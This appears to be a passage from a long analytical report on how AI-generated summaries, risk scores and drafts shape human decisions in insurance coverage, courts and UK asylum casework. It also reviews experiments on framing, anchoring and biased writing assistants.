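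Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict insurers' use of AI to refuse care. The federal government has adopted a rule of this kind for a trial in Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people. The trial, called WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run for six years in six states, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), which reproduces Senate proceedings. Technology companies use AI to review selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Providers can ask for approval in advance. They can instead have the claim reviewed before payment, as DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains.

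The safeguard applies to negative results. Norwood's *New WISeR model puts CMS squarely in the preauthorization business* reports that appropriately licensed clinicians must decide every recommendation for non-payment, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. The trial also excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS launches AI program to screen prior authorization requests* (2025) notes that several states prohibit similar payments when commercial insurers decide on coverage. A company paid this way has little financial reason to ensure its summaries include the evidence in favour of treatment, and the clinician who reads them might not notice if it is missing. In mid-2026 the trial was still in force while Congress moved to repeal it, according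 to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*.

### When a physician formally decides

Cigna's PxDx system shows how little review a physician's decision can involve. The system compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it, and flags mismatches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna rejected the claim that its doctors refused requests without examining them, and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings.

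If ProPublica's figures are right, a licensed physician made each of these decisions but could not have considered any patient's clinical history. SB 1120 would now prohibit that in California for decisions on medical necessity. Enforcing this would require the kind of record ProPublica obtained, because a denial letter with a doctor's name on it doesn't show how long the doctor spent reviewing the case.

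The dispute over nH Predict concerns a less direct influence. The software belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, and helps staff anticipate the care that patients will need after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software in place of physicians to refuse coverage. The judge dismissed most of their claims early because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

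UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but not refuse it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training and who review each patient's clinical information individually before deciding.

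Both accounts could be partly true. A prediction could influence which patients a coordinator refers, and when, even if a physician then reads every file carefully. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Such a target would pressure coordinators long before a physician became involved. STAT based its report on internal documents, and no court has ruled on the claim.

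The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians, and how the company evaluates and pays the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That figure doesn't separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's reviewers, who arrived at the same time.

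The court deferred the central question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide on coverage. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The case may eventually establish who made the coverage decisions, but it is less likely to establish what a physician must read before making one, because the contract claims are based on a promise about who would decide.

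## Courts, lawyers and asylum officials: a named human decides

The legal system ordinarily relies on the same kind of promise that is at issue in the nH Predict case, that a certain kind of person will make the decision. A judge signs a judgment and a lawyer signs a court filing, and each is responsible for the whole text, whoever or whatever drafted it. This safeguard therefore needs no threshold for AI influence. It also gives the losing side someone to appeal against or complain about, although a signature doesn't show what that person read.

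### A score that must not be determinative

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a risk score when sentencing. Eric Loomis, accused of involvement in a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, software that uses an interview and a person's criminal record to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. He scored high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the risk assessment along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, ruled out probation and sent him to prison for six years.

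Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its weighting of the factors secret, and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must also carry a warning about their limits, including that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

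"Not determinative" is an easy threshold to meet, because a score can influence a sentence a good deal without determining it, and a judge can nearly always find independent reasons. Suppose a judge inclined towards four years in prison sees "high risk" and imposes six. The gravity of the crime would support either sentence, so the written reasons would look the same. Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That was a claim about counterfactual influence, the difference between the decision made with an AI output and the one that would have been made without it. Nobody could test the claim, because the judge had already seen the scores. The SCHUFA court at least had a description of how lenders behaved in many cases.

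Loomis knew that the score existed, however, and could read it, check the answers that went into it and argue about it in open court. People often don't know that a court or an official has used a summary or an AI-assisted draft.

### What counts as helping a judge in the EU

The AI Act classifies tools for judges by their task. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers either kind of help sufficient, even if the system doesn't recommend a judgment. How the judge uses the system in practice is not decisive. The draft gives these examples, among others:

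| What the tool does for the judge | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning from the facts and the applicable law | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text | Likely to be high-risk |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Searches for cases by keyword or area of law | Not covered |
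| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |

The draft separates retrieving information from interpreting it. Software interprets information if it assigns a meaning, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion. Transcription therefore falls outside point 8(a), even though the transcript may become evidence and a mistake in it could harm someone. The Commission adds that this could change if software also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

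The chronology is the hardest of these examples to defend. Suppose a warehouse worker claims that her employer dismissed her for reporting a broken fire door, and the evidence runs to nine hundred pages of emails, rotas and messages. The court's software lists two late arrivals in March, a written warning on 2 April and the dismissal on 20 April, but leaves out her 1 April email reporting the door. Every date is correct, and the list contains no judgement about anyone. But a judge who starts from it will see an unpunctual employee, when the email would have led the judge to question why the warning came the day after her report.

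According to the draft, such a tool organises factual material "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions" from it. But software can't pick four events out of several hundred without a standard of relevance, and relevance depends on what the case is about. Dates can also need interpretation. If the worker sent her email on 1 April and the manager testifies that he first opened it on the 25th, an entry reading "1 April: employer learns of broken door" settles a disputed fact. Under the Commission's test, a tool that resolves an ambiguity is helping to interpret the facts. The example would be sounder if limited to tools that list every dated document and show conflicting dates side by side.

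Courts have always used chronologies, often ones drafted by a party with an interest in the result. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, because the two opposing sides know the evidence and the worker's lawyer will bring up the email at the hearing. But that protection depends on the worker having a lawyer, or at least on the court showing her the list, and the draft's classification requires neither.

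The last tool in the table could also help by flagging that the judgment never mentions the email. But it would do so only after the judge has drafted a decision, and by then they may be reluctant to start again.

Tools for the parties' own lawyers fall outside point 8(a), because those lawyers don't act for the court. A court-appointed expert carrying out a specific task on the court's instructions may sometimes count as acting for the court, so an AI system intended for analysing the evidence in that expert's report could be high-risk. For disputes settled outside court, the Commission mentions a separate trigger in the EU's amended directive on consumer disputes. If a dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must inform the parties, who can request human review of the outcome. The rule covers actions that influence whether the body takes a case or what the outcome is,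 but not purely administrative tasks.

### Two American orders issued before anyone had checked them

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders with serious errors that came from AI-assisted drafts. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. He withdrew it in July after a lawyer pointed out the errors. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties unrelated to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers raised the errors.

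Neither judge explained publicly how AI was involved until October, when Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask. Neals answered that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information in the court's file. In both cases, chambers had released a draft before the usual review.

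Both judges already had a review process, but the drafts went out without it. This can be more likely when a draft is AI-assisted, because it reads like a finished opinion before anyone has checked it. A clerk's rough draft tends to have gaps and margin notes that show a colleague it isn't ready.

Neals put the ban on AI in writing; he had told his staff about it only verbally. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. The federal courts' administrative office had circulated interim guidance at the end of July 2025. Under that guidance, judges and staff may use AI, but they are expected to verify the results independently and are cautioned against delegating the core work of judging to AI.

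Attaching the cases is a good way to catch an invented precedent. It would not have caught the wrong parties in Wingate's order, which a second clerk would find only by checking the court file. It also would not show that a draft had left out one side's best argument. The errors of 2025 came to light because opposing lawyers knew the case and could prove that a quotation was false. If the citations had all been correct but the draft had given their main argument half a sentence, those lawyers could still have appealed, but they would have had no reason to suspect that the emphasis came from software.

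### What a lawyer has to check

American lawyers have a more explicit duty. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association applied its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules, but most states base theirs on the association's. Competence requires lawyers to understand an AI tool's abilities and limits, and to check its output as closely as the tool and task require. Candour to the court requires them to check citations and correct any false statements. Senior lawyers must also supervise how their staff use AI.

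Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not review them all by hand if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible, because a lawyer who must read every contract gains little from the summaries. But a small test can miss rare omissions. Suppose the tool misses a decisive clause in 1% of contracts and the lawyer tests it on twenty. The lawyer will find no omission about 82% of the time, and if 180 contracts remain, they should still expect nearly two of the remaining summaries to lack a decisive clause.

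The bar association's opinion also includes an influence threshold for disclosure. A lawyer must consult the client if an AI output, such as an estimate of whether the client would win at trial, will influence a significant decision in the case. "Influence" is a lower bar than Colorado's "materially influence", and the opinion doesn't exempt summaries. However, the lawyer must recognise the influence, which is hard if a summary has omitted a clause that would have changed their advice.

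Since 2025, California's Rule 10.430 has required courts that let staff use generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to check the AI's output, and require disclosure if a work released to the public consists entirely of that output. Adding one human-written sentence would seem to avoid the disclosure requirement, much as adding one human click might seem to avoid a rule on "solely automated" decisions. Rule 10.430 doesn't apply to judges when they decide cases. California has only a recommended standard for that work.

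In England and Wales, official guidance reminds judges that they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. In *Ayinde*, in June 2025, the High Court warned lawyers that they must check AI research against authoritative sources. The immigration tribunals have faced the same problem. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal dealt with AI hallucinations (false material that a system invents) and lawyers' supervision of their staff.

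These warnings have not ended the problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted a hundred suspected and confirmed British cases by October. The tally probably reflects how easily people can detect this kind of error more than how common it is compared with others. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a cited case doesn't exist, but finding an omission requires going back to the source record.

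### The Home Office's pilot

An asylum applicant in the UK has less chance than a litigant to correct an AI summary. The Home Office, the interior ministry, has introduced two tools for the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed fifty pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official information about the applicant's country. Both use GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, so the tools' error rates may not apply to newer models.

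The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024. The summarisation pilot, in two decision-making units, compared 334 cases handled by staff who had the tool with 95 handled by a smaller group who did not. Staff with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. In a separate pilot, the policy tool saved 37 minutes per case.

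Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That seems to be only six people, since the survey had 26 responses.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found their quality similar in both groups. Specialists had already removed 9% of the summaries, so this is reassuring only about the ones they approved, and the pilot tested a safer process than sending summaries straight to caseworkers. The department acknowledged that the pilots were small, the units were unrepresentative and the methods relied on self-reports from staff. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

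None of the eleven caseworkers interviewed about the summaries thought the tool had influenced their decisions, or even that it could. They may have been right, but people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. A caseworker can report that a summary "oriented" them to a claim without knowing what they would have noticed if they had started with the transcript. Some complained that the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which reduced the time saved. The designers had left references out of the pilot to simplify the system.

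### Reading everything and saving time

The policy tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states the government's position that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, because it only assists them. They must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and quality checks include whether they considered every document the claimant submitted. In another answer, Norris said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots.

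If caseworkers follow that instruction, a bad summary should do limited harm. Their involvement would also almost certainly be "meaningful" under Article 22A, the UK's test for solely automated decisions. But the minister's statement that the tool cannot decide a claim describes only its formal role, not how much the summary affects the caseworker who decides.

Suppose an applicant says that her husband's family threatened to kill her and that she never went to the police. On page 38 of the transcript, she explains that her husband's brother runs the local police station. A summary could include the threats and her failure to report them but omit the brother, without stating anything false. A caseworker who reads only the summary may conclude that she could have asked for protection in her home country.

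In March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on both tools. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, commissioned it. Courts need not follow the opinion, but its main factual point, that both tools create new text which can leave out material facts, is hard to dispute. An index would only direct a caseworker to the original. The barristers cite research suggesting that language models can miss information in the middle of a long document and struggle with what a speaker implies but doesn't state. Both weaknesses could matter in a fifty-page interview with a frightened person.

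The barristers base their legal argument on the duty to consider everything material to a claim. If a caseworker properly considers all the source material, using a summary as an aid raises no issue on this ground. But if the caseworker relies instead on a summary that omits something relevant, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker never considered that evidence, even though the software processed it. The barristers also argue that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and to see the summaries. They think the department must make proper enquiries into accuracy, bias and alternatives before adopting such tools.

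The barristers also question whether caseworkers can save so much time and still read everything. They suspect that staff will rely on the summaries to a material extent, since otherwise the tools would have little purpose. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, goes too far in arguing that time is saved only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A person who knows the outline of a story reads the full version faster, and a caseworker returning to a file after several weeks may need only a reminder. But these explanations have to account for a saving of a third of the reading time, and the published evaluation doesn't show how much of each transcript people read.

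The barristers suggest software that labels the transcript instead, for instance by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. This could avoid much of the problem by taking the caseworker to the applicant's own words, though the index could still miss a paragraph. The barristers see a stronger case for AI summaries of long correspondence in litigation, where the parties can direct the judge to anything important at a hearing. An asylum applicant can appeal after a refusal but has no chance to correct the summary before the decision.

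Applicants don't know about the summary. In response to a freedom of information request, the Home Office justified this by saying that the caseworker must still review the full transcript. The department therefore relies on caseworkers reading the full transcript both to make the tool safe and to justify not mentioning it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's output against the original. This doesn't necessarily contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

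### What the checks found after the rollout

EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that, once the summarisation tool was in use, Home Office specialists checked 203 of its summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have applied a different standard, so the increase doesn't prove that the tool got worse. In the pilot, specialists removed failed summaries before caseworkers saw them, whereas nobody checks most summaries now. The sample was about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, so if it was typical, thousands of defective summaries could have reached caseworkers.

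The failure rate may also understate omissions. Illingworth, quoting a Home Office disclosure, explains that a summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for orientation or if it scores two or below for consistency with the facts. The specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone doesn't fail it. The summary that omitted the police chief's relationship to the applicant could pass because everything in it is consistent with the transcript. Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

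The policy tool gets less scrutiny. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation, found no quality control for the text the tool generates and no plans for an independent audit. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and questions the promised efficiency. According to EIN, average monthly initial decisions have fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, and the time between interview and decision has risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain these changes, so the changes are weak evidence against the time savings in the pilot.

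Asylum decisions also had serious problems before the tools arrived. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites the National Audit Office's finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that core decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, partly because managers emphasised productivity. Someone could use these findings to defend the tools, since a tired caseworker may also overlook page 38 when working without them. The findings also give reason to doubt that staff under pressure to finish cases will read a whole transcript after reading a summary of it.

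Scrutiny so far has come mainly from campaigners, parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. One reported refusal shows that false material can get past an official. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), an article in Russian, relays a Guardian report that British authorities refused asylum to a woman and child from Morocco on the basis of a document that AI had invented. Either of the Home Office's tools or some other program may have produced the document, but a human was responsible for the decision either way.

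The UK borders inspector may examine the Home Office's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector would not confirm which topics were being considered. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that AI only helps them navigate interview records and policy information. An inspector with access to the case system could test this claim by comparing a sample of refusals with the full transcripts and, if the system keeps access logs, checking whether the caseworkers had opened the transcripts.

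## How summaries, framing and drafts change decisions

None of the caseworkers who spoke to the Home Office's evaluators thought that AI summaries had influenced their asylum decisions. Experiments can test such a belief by comparing the judgements of people shown an AI text with those of people shown the original material or nothing extra. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2023, mostly with members of the public. The AI text often changed people's judgements, but the size of the change depended heavily on how slanted the text was and what people read first.

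### Five routes to a different decision

AI can indirectly influence a decision in at least five ways. Suppose a benefits official must decide whether a warehouse worker with a back injury qualifies for disability benefit. His file is ninety pages long, and software has prepared a text for the official to read or sign.

A summary can change a decision by leaving out a fact. The man's physiotherapist wrote that he can stand for only ten minutes, but the summary omits this, so the official concludes that he could work at a supermarket till.

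A summary can include every fact and still change how prominent each one is through order and emphasis. The summary opens with a good week in May, when he walked two miles, and puts his three hospital stays in the last line. The official assumes that the hospital stays came first and that he has been recovering since.

Framing, as psychologists use the word, means presenting the same fact in different terms. For example, a doctor may write that a patient "cannot lift his daughter", while the summary may read that he "reports some difficulty with lifting". An official who reads the summary then mistakes a firm limit for a mild complaint.

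Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives, even after seeing more. For example, an official who reads a summary suggesting a mild injury may settle on "moderate" after reading the whole file, while a colleague who started with the file calls the same injury severe.

A draft changes how much work each outcome takes. For example, an official deciding a claim can send the software's draft refusal with one click, but an award would need a new letter with new reasons. The official is unsure, has eleven claims left that day, and sends the refusal.

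The draft letter comes close to recommending a refusal, but the other routes can change the result even if the text never mentions an outcome. The routes also overlap. For example, a summary that omits the physiotherapist's note makes the whole file sound milder, and it also anchors the official's judgement if they read it first. Most experiments therefore test several routes at once.

### One-sided summaries of balanced evidence

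Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came close to testing selection by itself. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The control group saw only these results. The other groups also saw a 100-word summary of them, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore contained no information that the control group lacked.

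The one-sided summaries still changed people's views. On a six-point scale, a benefits-only summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and a harms-only summary made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a shift of that size can change decisions. If officials approve half of all claims, their judgements follow a bell curve, and a favourable summary shifts every judgement by that much, they would approve about 60%. The extra approvals would all be claims they would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

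Harms-only summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but benefits-only summaries had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

People who knew less about a topic responded more strongly to the benefits-only summaries. It is unclear whether this would apply to an experienced official, who knows the benefit rules well but has never heard of this claimant.

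The participants could not click on the results, had nothing at stake, and answered straight after reading, whereas an official has a duty to look further. Even so, the balancing evidence was on the same page as the summary and did not cancel its effect. This weakens the argument, which banks and software makers could both use, that an incomplete summary is harmless if the full record is available.

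### Summaries that change the tone

Xu and colleagues asked for slanted summaries. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text without being asked to. The University of California San Diego team had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another language model then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed, which happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models.

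They also measured emphasis by dividing each source into three equal parts and calculating how closely the summary resembled each part. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Such a tool could underrepresent a physiotherapist's note that appears halfway through a file.

Most changes of tone were mild. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks them down for four models. In Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

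The overall rate is probably also too high, because the labelling model makes mistakes. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it erred independently on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, the labels could differ in up to 15% of pairs even when every summary kept the original tone. The study's two Llama models had about that rate on Amazon reviews. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that mislabels a review may well mislabel its summary in the same way, so some of the changes are surely real.

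To test whether a change of tone matters, Alessa and colleagues showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. In a reply to reviewers, the researchers add that participants would also pay 4.5% more for the same product.

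The university presents the first result as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of more than 60%. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that misrepresented neutral or negative reviews as positive, so the experiment measured the effect of a serious error rather than a typical summary. If such errors occur in 4% of summaries and each raises purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries is about 1.3 points. A shop might hardly notice that, but at the same error rate, an official who reads 25 summaries a day would get on average one seriously misleading summary a day.

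One reviewer objected that the paper has no comparison with summaries written by people, who also choose what to stress. The team answered that companies use language models at a scale where human summarisers are not feasible. That answer is fair for millions of product reviews but less convincing for official decisions, where the realistic alternatives are a clerk's memo or reading the file.

The reviewer also doubted that every change of tone is a fault, and one of the paper's examples supports that doubt. A customer calls a tablet "fun" and "useful", then lists problems with storage and connections, and finally returns it. The model labelled the review neutral and the AI summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. But the summary might be more useful to a shopper who wants to know whether this customer was satisfied.

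The team tried eighteen methods to fix these problems, and none worked for every model and every kind of error. In one method, the model summarised the beginning, middle and end of a review separately and then joined the parts. The summaries resembled their sources more closely overall, but the share that leaned towards the beginning rose from 7% to 15%.

Summaries already on the market skew in different directions. Quan, in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. For low-quality hotels, the inflation was about twice the average, and it was also larger for hotels with few reviews. In the San Diego data on Amazon, by contrast, summaries more often played down praise. An organisation therefore can't assume which way its own tool skews.

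Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews because the software picks out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews use similar language. Giving more weight to repeated material would be dangerous in a case file, where a decisive fact often appears only once. In the mortgage example, the bank's letter appears once, while the missed payments may appear on every statement. Zhai and Ching studied reviews, so this is only a plausible explanation of how a summary could leave out such a letter.

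### What people read first

Officials who have a summary usually also have the file, so it matters whether reading the file undoes the summary's effect. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 278 American adults and four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend and rated it on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. They then read an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews, in random order, and rated the product again after each.

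The researchers edited Amazon's real AI summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features. They combined these with positive or negative reviews, so some participants read a summary that praised a camera's picture quality, followed by customers' complaints about it.

On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction. In the paper's regression, the estimated shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the customer reviews and about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same effect in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

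Negative summaries had a far larger effect than positive ones. When the summary came first, the same estimates imply a shift of about 1.5 points for a negative summary and 0.3 for a positive one. The sellers' descriptions may have already made participants fairly favorable, leaving more room to move down than up. But if the asymmetry carries over to official decisions, an unfairly negative summary would harm an applicant more than an unfairly positive one would help.

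The result on reading order gives some support to the Home Office's rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence. People who read a summary first did correct themselves when the original material contradicted it. But they had only four short reviews to read, and in the conflicting cases all four disagreed with the summary. One sentence on page 38 of an interview transcript is much easier to miss, particularly for someone who already thinks they know the story. Reading the transcript first and keeping the summary as a reminder would be safer, but would probably save less time.

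Participants also sometimes misjudged their own reactions. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating further, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. The phrase may be a little strong, because a person can be influenced more by one source and sensibly consider another more helpful, and the ranking did match the influence in two thirds of cases. The results still suggest that the caseworkers' confidence in their own independence is weak evidence that they are independent.

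The experiment has other limits. Participants didn't buy anything, and the edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones. The summaries and reviews also differed in form. A review that describes a shutter jamming in the middle of a photo shoot may be persuasive because of the detail, whether or not a human wrote it. In roughly half of all cases, reading the summary did not change the participant's rating.

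### Drafts for doctors to send

In many American hospitals, AI drafts replies to patients' messages, and doctors can edit the drafts before sending them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test of this arrangement by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 fictitious patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts.

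Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients unedited, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct any given error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, and that some errors had serious safety implications. Three quarters of the doctors still considered the drafts safe.

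These figures imply that, for each faulty draft, between four and eight doctors changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that checked its logs would count those replies as edited, and might conclude that a doctor had reviewed them properly. But an edit shows only that someone read at least part of the draft, not that they compared it with the patient's record.

All twenty doctors worked from drafts, so the study couldn't measure how many mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. The sample was also small, and doctors may be less careful with fictional patients.

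Evidence from real clinics suggests that many clinicians resist AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in other pilots adopted the drafts, and nearly all of those who did so edited them before sending.

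Doctors edited some drafts substantially. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain that the doctor replaced with a 59-word reply. In another example, the doctor kept the first paragraph unchanged and rewrote the second to fit the patient.

The New York results contradict those of Biro and colleagues less than they seem to. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff could start from the draft, start from a blank page or use their normal reply screen, so ignoring the draft took no extra work. Ignoring a draft is harder for a benefits official who has to delete a refusal letter before writing an award. We also learn little from low use about the drafts that clinicians did accept, and those are the ones in which an error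 could reach a patient.

Effort probably explains part of the resistance. In Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*, Timothy Burdick, a doctor who worked on a Dartmouth study of drafted messages, said that someone who has to change 75% of a message may spend more time than if they had written it from scratch. A poor draft is therefore easy to reject. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the drafts to each doctor's communication style improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%.

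Fewer edits are good if the drafts contain fewer errors, as they did here. But doctors who need to make fewer edits also have less reason to read the text closely, and any remaining error will be in a message that otherwise sounds like them. Whether they would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors is an open question, and it matters for drafts of any kind of decision.

### Writing assistants that change the writer's mind

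A draft may also affect the beliefs of the person editing it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. The models then were far weaker than current ones, so the effect evidently doesn't require very capable AI.

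Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments, involving 2,582 participants in total, on topics including standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale (*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*).

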